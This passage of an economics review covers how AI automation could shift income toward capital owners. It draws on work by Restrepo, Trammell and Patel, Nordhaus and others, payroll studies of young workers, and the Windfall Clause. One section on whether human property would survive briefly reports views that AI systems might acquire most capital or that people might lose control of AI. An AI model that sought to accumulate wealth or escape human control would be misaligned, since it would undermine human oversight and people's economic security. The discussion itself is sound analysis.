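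The top row shows how much more compute machines might need to take over all the essential work. To match all human brains combined, computers would need between 80,000 and 8 million times their present capacity. By Restrepo's figures, capacity grew a thousandfold between 1980 and 2007 and roughly a thousandfold again by 2023. At the more recent pace, computers would reach the required capacity in about 25 to 40 years. The row does not give today's labour share, because the equation applies only after machines have taken over that work.

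Counting a whole brain's worth of compute for each worker probably overstates the human share. A brain also handles vision, balance and daydreaming, and a computer can add up a column of figures with far less computation than an accountant's brain uses. If replacing a worker took a thousandth as much compute, the labour share would fall much sooner. Wages would not necessarily fall, though, because if the saving applied equally to every job, each unit of compute would also produce a thousand times as much.

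### Why total wages would not fall

Restrepo also proves that total wages under AGI would be at least as high as before it. Suppose the average worker earned $50,000 before AGI and only $40,000 afterwards. Ten workers with a typical mix of skills could then set up a "no-AGI zone" and work as they used to. They would produce $500,000 a year, and the rest of the economy would lose only the $400,000 they had been adding, so total output would rise by $100,000. But a competitive economy already produces as much as it can, so this gain is impossible. Average pay must therefore be at least $50,000.

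The proof assumes constant returns to scale, meaning that a small economy produces as much per person as a large one. Ten people could not run a hospital or make antibiotics, so an actual zone would have to be big. The result also covers only the total, so a translator could lose most of her income while surgeons gained more than she lost.

The comparison is also with an economy that has no compute. Thompson and colleagues think it is unclear whether workers would gain if today's partly automated economy became fully automated. People who wanted to keep working as they do in 2026 would have to outbid AI companies for the computers they need. Thompson and colleagues add that wages have tended to fall when automation took over the most expert parts of a job, and they warn that the owners of AI could become powerful enough to pay workers less than the value of their work.

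### When land or energy is scarce

The no-AGI zone can fail if it needs something else scarce, such as land. Suppose the ten workers need ten acres, which used to rent for $5,000 each. If data centres and solar farms will now pay $60,000 an acre, the zone's rent rises to $600,000, more than its members can produce. Workers can then no longer protect their pay by going back to the old way of working, and wages could fall below what people need to live on.

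Restrepo thinks this danger is limited, because AGI would also help to expand the supply of land and energy. Even if it did not, he argues, wages and rents combined would still rise, and people own the land. But higher rents would not help tenants. Korinek and Stiglitz (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*, examine a case where machines are perfect substitutes for workers and natural resources are scarce. In this case, all the gains from higher productivity go to the owners of the resources in the long run.

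Horses were in the same position as those tenants. A "no-tractor zone" would have needed cropland to feed the horses and farmers to drive the teams. Once tractors arrived, both the land and the farmers could earn more without horses. Horses could produce almost nothing by themselves, and they owned no land whose rising value could have made up for their lost work.

### Gradual and sudden losses

How wages reach their final level depends on what holds automation back. If compute is scarce, employers automate the tasks that need the least compute first, and workers move gradually to harder ones. Restrepo finds that total wages rise throughout, although pay for a particular skill can fall for a while. If compute is plentiful but the algorithms are missing, companies automate each task as soon as they can, so wages move in jumps. People with a skill that machines still lack can earn a large premium,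 but they lose it abruptly when machines take over their last task.

Thompson and colleagues suspect that the transition could last so long that it matters more than the end point. Compute may not keep growing as it has, because annual improvement in processor performance per dollar slowed from 48 per cent in 1994–2004 to 8 per cent in 2008–13. Better algorithms can make up for some of this slowdown. Between 2014 and 2023, they improved language models as much as a 22,000-fold increase in compute would have.

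One of their reasons for expecting delay is already out of date. In 2025 the best AI scored 16 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of working out unfamiliar rules, while the average person scored 62 per cent. Later models have scored far higher.

### Why more capital has raised wages so far

Almost all income in Restrepo's economy eventually goes to the owners of compute. Trammell and Patel's *Capital in the 22nd Century* (December 2025) is about who those owners would be. Its title refers to the economist Thomas Piketty's *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013). Piketty argued that because the rich save more and earn higher returns, wealth becomes ever more concentrated unless wars or spendthrift heirs interrupt the process. Trammell and Patel think this has not been true so far but probably will be in the future.

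So far, accumulating capital has tended to limit what its owners earn from it. A worker with two hands gets little from a third hammer, so as hammers pile up, each one earns less and the people who can use them earn more. Trammell and Patel compare this to a desert where a few families own the oases. Suppose ten wells earn $100 a day each, for a total of $1,000. If the families dig ten more and the price of water drops until each well earns $40, their total income falls to $800 a day, and everyone else gets cheap water.

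Economists call capital and labour gross complements if accumulating capital lowers its share of income, and gross substitutes if accumulating it raises that share. Piketty thought they had long been gross substitutes. Most of the evidence contradicts this, including a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital does not easily replace labour in the United States. Capital's share of income in rich countries has mostly stayed between 20 and 40 per cent, although owners have accumulated vastly more capital.

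Full automation would end the labour shortage. If robots can build, run and repair other robots, an owner who goes from ten robots to twenty might earn almost twice as much, and the extra robots would not raise wages. Trammell and Korinek's *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023) reviews economic models of fully automated production and finds that full automation consistently speeds up growth and lowers the labour share.

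### Who would own the machines

Capital is already distributed much more unequally than income. In the US, the Gini coefficient is 0.42 for income, 0.75 for wealth and above 0.9 for publicly traded shares. Trammell bases the last figure on share ownership among American households, where the richest 1 per cent own 54 per cent of shares and the poorest half own 1 per cent.

The kind of capital people own also matters. About half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans is in property, mostly their own homes. An ordinary house in Kansas City doesn't help make chips or robots, and the very rich are unlikely to want it. Owning a home would still save a family rent, which could matter a great deal if housing became expensive, but it would give them little of the growth in income.

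Much of that growth may go to companies in which most people cannot invest. Private companies held 8 per cent of American corporate capital in 2000 and now hold 19 per cent. A young AI company's value lies largely in secret technology, and only large investors can afford to have experts assess it. AI might reverse the trend by making such companies easier to value or by helping small savers pool their money.

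Trammell and Patel illustrate where this could lead with an income Gini coefficient of 0.95, which would result if, for example, 5 per cent of people shared all income equally and everyone else received nothing. The figure represents the high level at which they think inequality would settle if everyone paid the same tax rate, saved the same proportion of income, earned the same return and suffered no sudden losses, but it is not a forecast from a model. They expect inequality to keep rising beyond that level because people do not save equally or earn equal returns.

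### Two families with different saving rates

Suppose two families each own $1 million of capital, earn 10 per cent a year on it and have no wages. The Greens save 80 per cent of their income and the Browns save 40 per cent, so the Greens' wealth grows by 8 per cent a year and the Browns' by 4 per cent.

| | Greens' wealth | Browns' wealth | Greens' share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $1 million | $1 million | 50% |
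| After 50 years | $47 million | $7.1 million | 87% |
| After 100 years | $2.2 billion | $51 million | 98% |

The Browns' annual spending rises from $60,000 in the first year to about $3 million a century later, but their share of all wealth falls from half to about 2 per cent. If the Greens also earned 12 per cent because they could invest in private companies, they would end up with about 190 times as much wealth as the Browns, instead of 44 times.

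In an economy that still needed workers, the Greens' saving would push returns down and wages up, and the Browns' children could get good jobs or start businesses. After full automation, the most successful entrepreneurs would be AI systems that somebody already owned. A family that had no capital, or had spent it all, would have no way to earn more. Real fortunes do not grow as smoothly as in the table, since heirs divide them, give them away and make bad investments. Trammell and Patel expect these interruptions to become rarer as people live longer and use trusts to stop their descendants from spending the money.

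### Poor countries stop catching up

For about 75 years, the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest. They have plenty of workers with too little equipment, so importing machines and methods from abroad raises output quickly. If machines can run without workers, a country with a tenth as much capital per person as the United States would stay roughly a tenth as rich. Oil or minerals could help some countries, but natural resources earn only about 5 per cent of the world's income, and foreigners own many of the resources in poor countries.

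Korinek and Stiglitz show that new technology could make a country poorer. Suppose the world's output is 100 and workers receive 60 of it. A country with half the world's workers and no capital earns 30. If automation raises output to 110 but cuts the labour share to 50 per cent, workers receive 55 and the country earns only 27.5. In a garment-exporting country where people already live near subsistence, such a loss could push them below it.

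This loss might be temporary. In Korinek and Stiglitz's model, higher profits lead to more investment, which eventually raises wages again if capital and labour are the only inputs. If land or minerals are also scarce, workers can lose permanently. A government can tax winners at home to compensate losers, but many of the winners live abroad. INET's *Artificial Intelligence Could Mean Large Increases in Prosperity*, a shorter version of their argument, suggests that poor countries should rely less on factory exports and more on farming and services such as tourism and healthcare.

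### A global tax on capital

Trammell and Patel conclude that a global tax on capital, with higher rates for larger fortunes, would be essentially the only way to stop inequality from becoming extreme. If the Greens kept saving at the same rate, an annual tax of 4 per cent of their wealth would cut its growth from 8 to 4 per cent, and the gap with the Browns would stop widening. They prefer to redistribute capital itself, because ownership brings power as well as income. They accept that this would slow growth more than it would today, because growth would depend directly on how much people saved.

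Capital is easier to move than people, so a country that taxes it may drive it away. Suppose an investor has $1 million in each of two countries. One raises its tax, so she reinvests all her profits from both in the other. At a return of 5 per cent, the low-tax country will hold twice as much of her capital as the high-tax one after a little over eight years. At 100 per cent, which might be possible with robots that build robots, this takes about seven months.

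Owners could also put their capital in more places. Companies now need countries with skilled workers, but an automated factory could run almost anywhere, perhaps even in international waters or in space. Large countries can put pressure on today's tax havens because most havens are small. In 2010, the United States threatened foreign banks with a 30 per cent tax on payments from America and got Switzerland to give up its banking secrecy. But in a fully automated economy, the country with the lowest taxes might attract so much capital that it outgrew the countries trying to punish it. Trammell and Patel's main hope is that AI will make international agreements easier to monitor and enforce.

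### Whether the labour share would reach zero

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, accepts that AI could raise capital's share of income from 30 to 70 per cent, but thinks 100 per cent would require extreme conditions. One such condition is that machines become perfect substitutes for people, which he says would make labour worthless. In Restrepo's model, machines are also perfect substitutes, but workers still earn the value of the compute they save. Labour's share of income falls to zero only because compute keeps growing.

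The other possibility is that capital grows for ever, which can happen only if investors always earn enough to make saving worthwhile. Albrecht supposes that savers want a return of 3 per cent and that AI hardware loses 30 per cent of its value each year, mostly because better models replace it. A new machine would then have to earn 33 per cent a year, however many machines already existed. If returns fell below that, investment would only replace old machines, and workers would keep some of the income.

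Obsolescence limits the growth of capital less than this suggests. Suppose a $1,000 chip has to earn $330 a year, and a year later an equally good chip costs $700. The new chip has to earn only $231 a year, so adding the same computing power is easier to justify. A shortage of land or energy could stop capital from growing, but on Korinek and Stiglitz's analysis the gains might then go to landowners instead of workers. Even if Albrecht is right and capital's share stops at 80 per cent, workers would receive only a fifth of income, compared with more than half in American business today.

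Zvi Mowshowitz objects in his blog post *Dos Capital* that it makes little sense to ask how easily capital replaces labour once it has already done so. Albrecht's analysis is more useful for the decades before that, when most people would still be working.

### Who would bear the tax

Albrecht also argues that a capital tax would hurt workers during those decades. He reasons that people stop saving if they cannot earn the return they want, so a tax leads to fewer machines and lower wages.

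Suppose each machine costs $100,000 and savers want to earn $5,000 a year on it after tax. A worker's first machine adds $20,000 to annual output, the second $12,000, the third $8,000 and the fourth $6,000. Without a tax, all four are worth buying. Together they add $46,000, of which savers receive $20,000 and the worker receives the remaining $26,000 as higher pay. With a 50 per cent tax on the return, a machine has to earn $10,000, so only two are worth buying. They add $32,000, of which savers and the government receive $10,000 each and the worker $12,000. The worker has lost $14,000 in pay, and even if the government gave him all the revenue, he would be $4,000 worse off.

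A global tax would stop owners from moving their capital, but it could not make them save. However, the example assumes that savers stop investing once their return drops below 5 per cent. People who build up wealth for status or influence, whose fortunes worry Trammell and Patel most, might keep saving at 3 per cent and so bear part of the tax themselves.

The argument is also much weaker after full automation. In Restrepo's basic equation, wages do not depend on the amount of compute, so a tax that slowed the growth of compute would not change wages. The same tax could therefore be harmful while workers still need machines to be productive, but much less harmful once they don't. Albrecht and others point out that governments could also tax consumption or land.

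### Whether people would still want people

Ben Thompson, who writes about the technology business, doubts that any of this would be a problem. In Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, he argues that if AI can do everything, everyone can have everything, and it hardly matters who owns the robots. He also expects people to keep wanting things such as podcasts, art and romance from other people. He says that if Trammell and Patel assume envy will survive in a world of plenty, they should assume that the desire for human company will survive too, and create jobs. Farming's share of American employment fell from 81 per cent in 1810 to about 1 per cent two centuries later, and people found other work.

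Robots could make food for everyone, but someone with no wages, savings or public support still could not buy it. Mowshowitz makes this objection to people who would leave everything to the market.

Thompson's case for jobs depends on lasting demand for human-made goods, which in turn depends on who holds the wealth. In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), Trammell argues that wealth will gradually pass to people who prefer investing to buying human services. Some of the rich already compete over rockets and company shares more than over servants. In *Economics of AGI episode w Alex Imas and Phil Trammell*, Patel gives the example of Mark Zuckerberg, who hires martial arts instructors but keeps most of his wealth in Meta shares. Imas replies that if returns on capital fall, the rich will have less reason to invest and will spend more. That would help workers only if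 returns fell before most of the wealth had passed to people who simply want more of it.

### Whether human property would survive

Trammell and Patel assume in their projection that people would still own nearly everything. Mowshowitz thinks this is the least believable part of it. If AI systems could legally own property, those that invested best would gradually acquire most of the capital. Without that right, they would find it hard to trade with one another, although they would be doing almost all the work. Governments have often seized the wealth of groups that were rich but politically weak, and humans could become such a group.

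Thompson also finds it odd to imagine such extraordinarily capable AI still obeying the property laws of 2025. He thinks it more likely that people would lose control of it altogether, or change their ideas about property as everything became abundant. Jan Kulveit, one of the researchers who described gradual disempowerment, expects the human share of capital to fall to roughly zero, because AI systems would be better than people at identifying which new assets were worth owning.

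Trammell and Patel say they are exploring what follows if Piketty's model comes to apply, and they did not set out to answer this objection. Their conclusions about rich and poor families hold only while courts and police enforce human claims to property. AI systems that reliably served their owners could go on enforcing those claims, so the threat to property depends mostly on whether people can build such systems and keep them under control.

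If people did keep control, Mowshowitz thinks poverty would be easy to prevent. If output per person grew a hundredfold, a 1 per cent tax on that output, shared equally, would give everyone today's average income. The tax would barely reduce inequality, since it would leave the other 99 per cent of income where it was. Mowshowitz thinks inequality matters mainly because great wealth can buy political power. He also doubts that voters could make anyone pay even a small tax once voters had lost their economic and military importance.

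## Who has gained from AI so far

In models of full automation, the owners of machines end up with almost all income. Past innovators kept a far smaller share of the value they created. In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*, the economist William Nordhaus (2004) estimated that they captured about 2.2 per cent of the value of new technology in American business between 1948 and 2001. Their customers got nearly all the rest, mostly through lower prices.

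### How Nordhaus reached 2 per cent

A company that finds a cheaper way to make something can keep the saving as profit or pass it on to customers. Nordhaus compared productivity growth with profits in American business outside farming to estimate how much of these savings companies kept. He concluded that innovators captured about 7 per cent of a saving at first, and judged that they then lost about a fifth of that extra profit each year as rivals caught up.

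Suppose an invention saves $100 a year for ever. The innovator keeps $7 of that in the first year and 20 per cent less each year after. Discounted at 9 per cent a year, a rate that roughly reproduces Nordhaus's result, the innovator's profits are worth about $26 today and the savings about $1,211, so the innovator's share is 2.2 per cent.

This figure is an average across the whole economy, so some innovators kept much more and others lost money. It also includes only profits above an ordinary return on investment.

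AI developers could keep a larger share of the gains if they can hold off their rivals for longer. Very few companies can afford to train a leading model, and one that used its own AI to speed up its research might stay ahead indefinitely. If the innovator in the example never lost its advantage, its share would be 7 per cent instead of 2.2 per cent. But so far, AI companies have found it hard to stay far ahead of one another.

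### What users gain

Economists call the benefit people get from a product beyond what they pay for it consumer surplus. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, measured it by asking about 1,900 American users in March 2026 whether they would give up all AI chatbots for a month in return for a payment. Each person saw one amount, picked at random from seven between $1 and $500. From the share who refused each amount, the researchers estimated that the average user would want $124.50. The total is then

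$124.50 × 115.3 million users × 12 months = about $172 billion a year.

The same method gave $116 billion in July 2025. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* has since raised the estimate to $183 billion for July 2026. All the growth since March came from new users, because the average value per user fell slightly.

A typical user gains much less than the average suggests. Half of users would have given up AI for a month for about $11.50. If everyone valued it at that amount, the total would be only $16 billion a year. But 12 per cent of users refused even $500. Counted at $500 each, they account for $60 of the $124.50 average.

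Frequent use was the best predictor of whether someone valued AI highly. Income was only weakly associated with valuing it highly, and having a university degree showed no clear association. So among Americans who use AI, the benefits do not seem to go mainly to the rich.

The answers were hypothetical, since nobody had to give anything up. People also tend to demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it, so asking what users would pay might have produced a much lower estimate. But the $500 limit hides how much the users who valued AI most would have wanted. The estimate also leaves out any harm from AI, such as lost skills.

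Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare their total with the roughly $14.2 billion that consumers worldwide spent on these tools in 2025. On those figures, the companies received at most 8 per cent of the combined value. Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025) quotes an earlier estimate that American users gained $97 billion in 2024 while the companies earned $7 billion in American revenue, which gives the companies a similar share.

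The researchers see this as consistent with Nordhaus's result, which they give as around 3 per cent. The comparison is rough, because Nordhaus measured profit and the researchers used revenue, most of which goes to costs. They also left out business customers. Anthropic alone now takes in more than $14.2 billion in three months from businesses and consumers together.

### What developers and chip makers earn

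Anthropic published its accounts in autumn 2026 because it was about to sell shares to the public. The table compares Anthropic's third quarter with that of Nvidia, which designs most of the chips that run AI.

| | Anthropic, quarter to 30 September 2026 | Nvidia, quarter to 25 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $17 billion | $115.8 billion |
| Revenue a year earlier | $1.4 billion | $57 billion |
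| Operating profit or loss | $0.6 billion loss | $77.5 billion profit |
| Net profit or loss | $23.3 billion loss | $65.3 billion profit |

Anthropic had made an operating profit of $974 million in the previous quarter. According to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026), the company mainly blamed computing capacity it had to buy at short notice and high prices. It also recorded $2 billion in charges for matching its employees' charitable donations. Without those charges and pay in shares, its profit would have been 15 per cent of revenue.

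The much larger net loss is mostly an accounting charge. Anthropic had borrowed money through notes that lenders can exchange for shares. As the company became more valuable, so did the notes, and accounting rules count the increase as a loss to the company. ABC News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) reports that such charges made up $94 billion of a $104 billion loss over nine months. Most of that loss was therefore a paper gain for the investors who held the notes.

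Anthropic has also promised to spend $895.4 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure, with $70 billion due within a year. The total equals about 13 years of revenue at the company's third-quarter pace. The long contracts should make computing cheaper, but the company will struggle to pay for them unless its sales keep growing quickly.

Nvidia kept about $56 of every $100 in sales as net profit, and its profit for the quarter was nearly four times Anthropic's revenue. It returned $28.1 billion to shareholders in those three months.

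### Investors' gains on paper

Anthropic raised $81.3 billion by going public in November, more than any company before it (CBS News, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*). Investors in the offering paid $83 a share. Trading opened at $111.50, which briefly valued the company at more than $2 trillion (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). The price had dropped to just over $97 by the end of the day (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). That left investors in the offering with a 17 per cent gain, while anyone who bought at the opening price had lost about 13 per cent.

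Other AI investors' shares fell in the autumn. An index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value in October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026). On 5 November the Nasdaq Composite, an index dominated by technology companies, fell 5.5 per cent. Reuters attributed the fall to doubts about how companies were financing AI and whether it would earn enough, and to fears that the Democrats' election victory would slow the building of data centres.

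As the fall in share prices shows, investors can lose their gains. Much of an AI shareholder's gain depends on profits that companies have yet to make, whereas a user who got help with a tax return last spring has already had the benefit. Because share ownership is concentrated, the richest households had the most to gain from the boom and the most to lose when prices fell.

### How competition limits profits

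Suppose an AI developer spends $100 on computing to answer a batch of customer enquiries and charges $400. A rival with an equally good model can take the business by charging $350, and the two may keep undercutting each other until the price is not far above $100.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, can have the same effect even if only one company sells a better model. A hosting company that downloads one pays nothing for its training, so it can afford to charge, say, $110. If the better model's answers are worth $50 more to the customer, its developer can charge at most $160. Once an open-weight model catches up, the developer can't charge the extra $50 unless it pays to train a better model.

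Anthropic's accounts show signs of this. Its revenue grew by $5.4 billion between the second and third quarters, about $600 million less than it would have without cheaper new models and discounts.

Marciniak's *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) cites Stanford figures showing that open-weight models came much closer to the best closed models on several tests in 2024. The leading open-weight models are now Chinese and some months behind the best American models, a difference many customers accept. Airbnb and DoorDash are among the American companies using Chinese models, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026).

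Marciniak warns that free models do not remove the need for advanced chips, large data centres and ways of reaching customers. A company that owns a cloud computing business can reserve scarce chips for itself, build its own model into software that people already use, and rent computers to its competitors. Competition between developers may therefore benefit users without reducing the profits of the developers' suppliers. Nvidia's margins suggest this is happening now, though other chip makers have strong reason to compete for Nvidia's business.

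### Fewer jobs for young workers

The most detailed American evidence on jobs comes from payroll records. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed between 3.5 and 5 million workers a month at companies that use the payroll firm ADP. They sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could do, then compared employment in November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, with employment in June 2026.

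Total employment in the sample grew by about 6 per cent, and even the most exposed group of occupations grew by 4 per cent. But among people aged 22 to 25, employment fell by 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups and rose by 10 per cent in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed jobs is now 19 per cent lower than it would be if it had kept pace with the other jobs. A year earlier the gap was 15 per cent. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

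Employers mostly hired fewer young people instead of dismissing those they already employed. Horse breeders likewise raised fewer foals when tractors arrived, but young people who aren't hired still need an income.

The losses were also greatest where people use AI to do a task outright. Where they use it more as an assistant, employment was flat or rising, especially for older workers. Base pay changed little with AI exposure, though the records leave out bonuses and shares.

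The researchers do not claim that AI caused the gap. Interest rates and remote work explain little of it in their data, but education explains more. Young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell 18 percentage points behind the least exposed fifth, and adjusting for the share of workers with degrees in each occupation reduces the difference to 9 points. This might mean something else has hurt graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. It could also mean AI is best at what people learn in formal education, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's own effect.

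Occupations exposed to AI also boomed during the pandemic, but they had fallen back to roughly their earlier position by November 2022 and kept falling for more than three years afterwards. A return to normal therefore cannot explain most of the later decline.

A more serious problem is that the gap is much smaller in official data. Between 2022 and 2024, it was about 13 points in the payroll sample but only 2 points in a large government survey, an estimate whose margin of error includes zero. A summary of *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026) attributes the discrepancy mainly to education, health care and public administration. ADP's records also contain relatively few small companies. The 19 per cent figure therefore describes the companies in the sample and may greatly overstate the national gap.

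Payroll records also miss freelancers. Marciniak cites research by Xiang Hui, Oren Reshef and Luofeng Zhou, who found that freelancers whose work overlapped with text and image generators lost jobs and income after those tools appeared, even if they had a strong record of past work.

### Why studies of jobs disagree

Researchers elsewhere have found anything from a clear effect on young people to almost none. *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (Banque de France, 2026) found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022, but found no discernible fall in total employment.

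Those two results are compatible because hiring can fall without reducing employment. If a company of 100 people loses and replaces 20 workers one year and 10 the next, its hiring halves but it still has 100 workers. American workers have been leaving their jobs less often since 2022, which makes it harder for anyone new to get hired.

Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026). Young Canadians were also finding fewer openings in jobs that AI can do little of, which suggests a general slump. In ADP's American payroll data, by contrast, youth employment grew in jobs less exposed to AI. The two countries may differ, or the companies in ADP's data may have been doing unusually well.

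The largest estimate, from the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, is that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict (Axios, *1m+ missing jobs*, 2026). White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. That fall accounts for less than half of the gap. The rest assumes that the old trend would have continued, and higher interest rates or overhiring during the pandemic could also have ended that trend. The report describes AI only as a possible cause.

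Together, the studies are good evidence that young people are finding it harder to get started in some office jobs. SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, notes similar results from other researchers in the United States and Britain. It is still unclear how much of this is due to AI, and none of the studies shows a collapse in total employment.

### Goldman Sachs's forecast

Two Goldman Sachs economists, Joseph Briggs and Sarah Dong, estimated in January 2026 that AI would displace 6 to 7 per cent of American jobs over the whole period in which businesses adopt it. Edwards (2026) reports in *‘Humans could go the way of horses’* that they expected unemployment to rise by only about 0.6 percentage points at its peak, or about a million people.

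The second number is so much smaller because people find other work. With about 160 million people employed, 6.5 per cent is roughly 10 million jobs. If those jobs disappeared evenly over ten years and each worker took a year to find another, about a million of these workers would be looking for work at any time. If the jobs disappeared over three years instead, the number would be well over three million.

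History supports Briggs and Dong, since only 40 per cent of Americans work in occupations that existed 85 years ago. But they assume that AI will make workers about 15 per cent more productive, which is far short of full automation. If machines could do the new jobs too, people who lost their jobs might never find others.

### Gaps between countries

Most of the world's largest AI computers are in two countries. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Pilz, Sanders and colleagues found that the United States had about 75 per cent of the computing power in their data and China had 15 per cent. Their data covered only an estimated 10 to 20 per cent of the world's total, so these shares are approximate.

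People elsewhere can still use AI over the internet, often for free, and the gap in use is much narrower. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) estimates that 24.7 per cent of working-age people in richer countries used generative AI in the second half of 2025, compared with 14.1 per cent in poorer ones. Six months earlier the figures were 22.9 and 13.1 per cent. The gap widened in percentage points, but the share of people using AI grew by about 8 per cent in both groups.

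The levels of use are less certain than the comparison. Microsoft puts use in the United States at about 28 per cent, while a survey cited by Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues found that 56 per cent of American adults were using generative AI by late 2025. Neither figure distinguishes people who rely on AI all day from those who tried it once.

Slower adoption can also protect jobs for a while. Suppose an AI tool costs $2,000 a year and saves a fifth of a clerk's time. An employer who pays the clerk $50,000 a year saves $10,000 in wages, but one who pays $4,000 saves only $800 and has no reason to buy the tool. Workers in India or the Philippines who answer calls for foreign companies have less protection, because those companies can switch to AI wherever they are.

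A country can also host data centres without gaining much from them. Marciniak reports that data centres used 22 per cent of Ireland's electricity in 2024, up from 5 per cent in 2015. In west London, where they contributed to a shortage of grid capacity, some housing developers heard in 2022 that they might have to wait until 2037 for a connection. Population growth and the switch to electric heating and cars also added to demand there.

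### The effect on American output

The economist Jason Furman (2026) estimates in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* that all this spending on data centres has raised US output by only about 0.3 per cent. Most of the money pays for imports, which do not count towards a country's output. If a company spends $100 million on a data centre and $70 million of that goes on chips made in Taiwan, American output rises by $30 million.

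Including the effect of the stock market boom raises Furman's estimate to about 0.6 per cent, because people tend to spend more when their shares go up. That part could reverse if share prices keep falling. Furman calls the evidence of higher productivity from AI "debatable and not large". The $183 billion of benefits to users is a separate gain, because output statistics mostly count what people pay. It equals a little over half a per cent of American output.

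### Why full automation could be different

Nordhaus's 2 per cent is compatible with the models in which owners receive almost everything, although it is sometimes cited as a reason for optimism about AI. Suppose AI machines worth $200 trillion earn an ordinary return of 5 per cent. Their owners receive $10 trillion a year even if competition has removed all extra profit from innovation, in which case innovators would have kept nothing by Nordhaus's measure. The benefits that reach customers go mostly to wage earners while the economy still needs workers, but after full automation they would go to whoever still had money to spend.

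The surveys of users have a similar limit. Someone with a salary might want $124.50 to give up a chatbot for a month, and might still want that much after losing the salary. The benefit would be real, but it wouldn't be income they could use to pay rent.

Studies of jobs exposed to AI compare them with less exposed jobs, so they would find no effect if AI and robots reduced demand for every kind of worker at the same rate. Total employment and pay would be better warnings, along with whether people who leave exposed jobs find other work at similar pay. As long as most of them do, the economy still has a shortage of human labour. A lasting fall in pay for plumbers and nurses as well as programmers would be much stronger evidence that the shortage was ending.

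## The Windfall Clause and other company promises

Because full automation would send most income to the owners of machines, some researchers want AI companies to promise part of it to everyone else before they earn it. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020), a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute that OpenAI helped to fund, sets out the best-known plan. A company that adopts the clause signs a contract to give away a rising share of its profits if they ever reach roughly 1 per cent of the world's output, the report's threshold for a windfall. Bostrom had sketched the idea in *Superintelligence*, where profits above perhaps a trillion dollars a year would go to all of humanity.

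### How much a company would owe

The report's brackets work like income tax bands. O'Keefe and colleagues offer them as an illustration, not a final design. The dollar amounts in the table are based on current world output, roughly $120 trillion a year.

| Yearly profit before tax, as a share of world output | In dollars | Share of the profit in this bracket that the company gives away |
|---|---|---|
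| Up to 0.1% | Up to $120 billion | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | $120 billion to $1.2 trillion | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | $1.2 trillion to $12 trillion | 20% |
| Above 10% | Above $12 trillion | 50% |

A company with profits of $2.4 trillion, or 2 per cent of world output, would owe nothing on the first $120 billion, $10.8 billion on the next $1.08 trillion and $240 billion on the remaining $1.2 trillion. In total it would owe about $251 billion, which is roughly 10 per cent of its profits, or $31 for each of the world's 8 billion people. A company with profits of 10 per cent of world output would owe about $2.2 trillion, which is 18 per cent of its profits, or about $270 a person.

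When the report came out, Saudi Aramco was the only company profitable enough to leave the lowest bracket. Nvidia now is too. At the pace of its latest quarter, it makes an operating profit of about $310 billion a year, on which it would owe $1.9 billion if it had signed. These small early payments are intended to give everyone practice while little money is at stake, and to make it harder for a company to argue later that it never meant to be bound.

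The brackets apply to each company separately, so the amount owed depends heavily on how many companies share the profits. One company earning 9 per cent of world output would owe about $1.9 trillion. Ten companies earning 0.9 per cent each would make the same total profit but owe only $96 billion between them. The clause therefore suits a future in which one or two companies dominate. It would raise little if the profits were spread among many developers, chip makers and cloud companies, even if most people owned no part of any of them.

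### Why a company might sign early

O'Keefe and colleagues argue that signing the Windfall Clause costs a company little while a windfall is distant and unlikely. In their example, a company has a 1 per cent chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060 onwards, and would then owe $488 billion a year. Discounted at about 10 per cent a year, those payments would be worth $65 billion today if they were certain. The 1 per cent chance reduces that to $649 million, about one and a half times what the drug company Gilead Sciences, the largest corporate donor of 2015, gave that year.

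A company that promised to share its profits could benefit at once. AI companies compete fiercely for researchers, some of whom care what their work is used for, and one study found that companies with a strong reputation for social responsibility paid 38 per cent less than those with a poor one. Governments might also be less inclined to seize or heavily tax a company that had made such a promise. In 1946 a Belgian mining company that had made a fortune from uranium for the atomic bomb worried about nationalisation, so it offered the colonial government of the Congo a large sum for social welfare. The governor refused because he did not want to draw attention to the size of the profits.

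Company directors must act in their shareholders' interests, but courts in Delaware, where many large American companies are registered, let them make reasonable charitable gifts. O'Keefe and colleagues think a court should judge the Windfall Clause by its expected cost on the day of signing, as it would judge share options. Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg options in 2005, when investors valued the company at $100 million. He had made more than $5.3 billion from them before tax by 2013, but that did not make the original decision unreasonable.

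### What the promise costs investors

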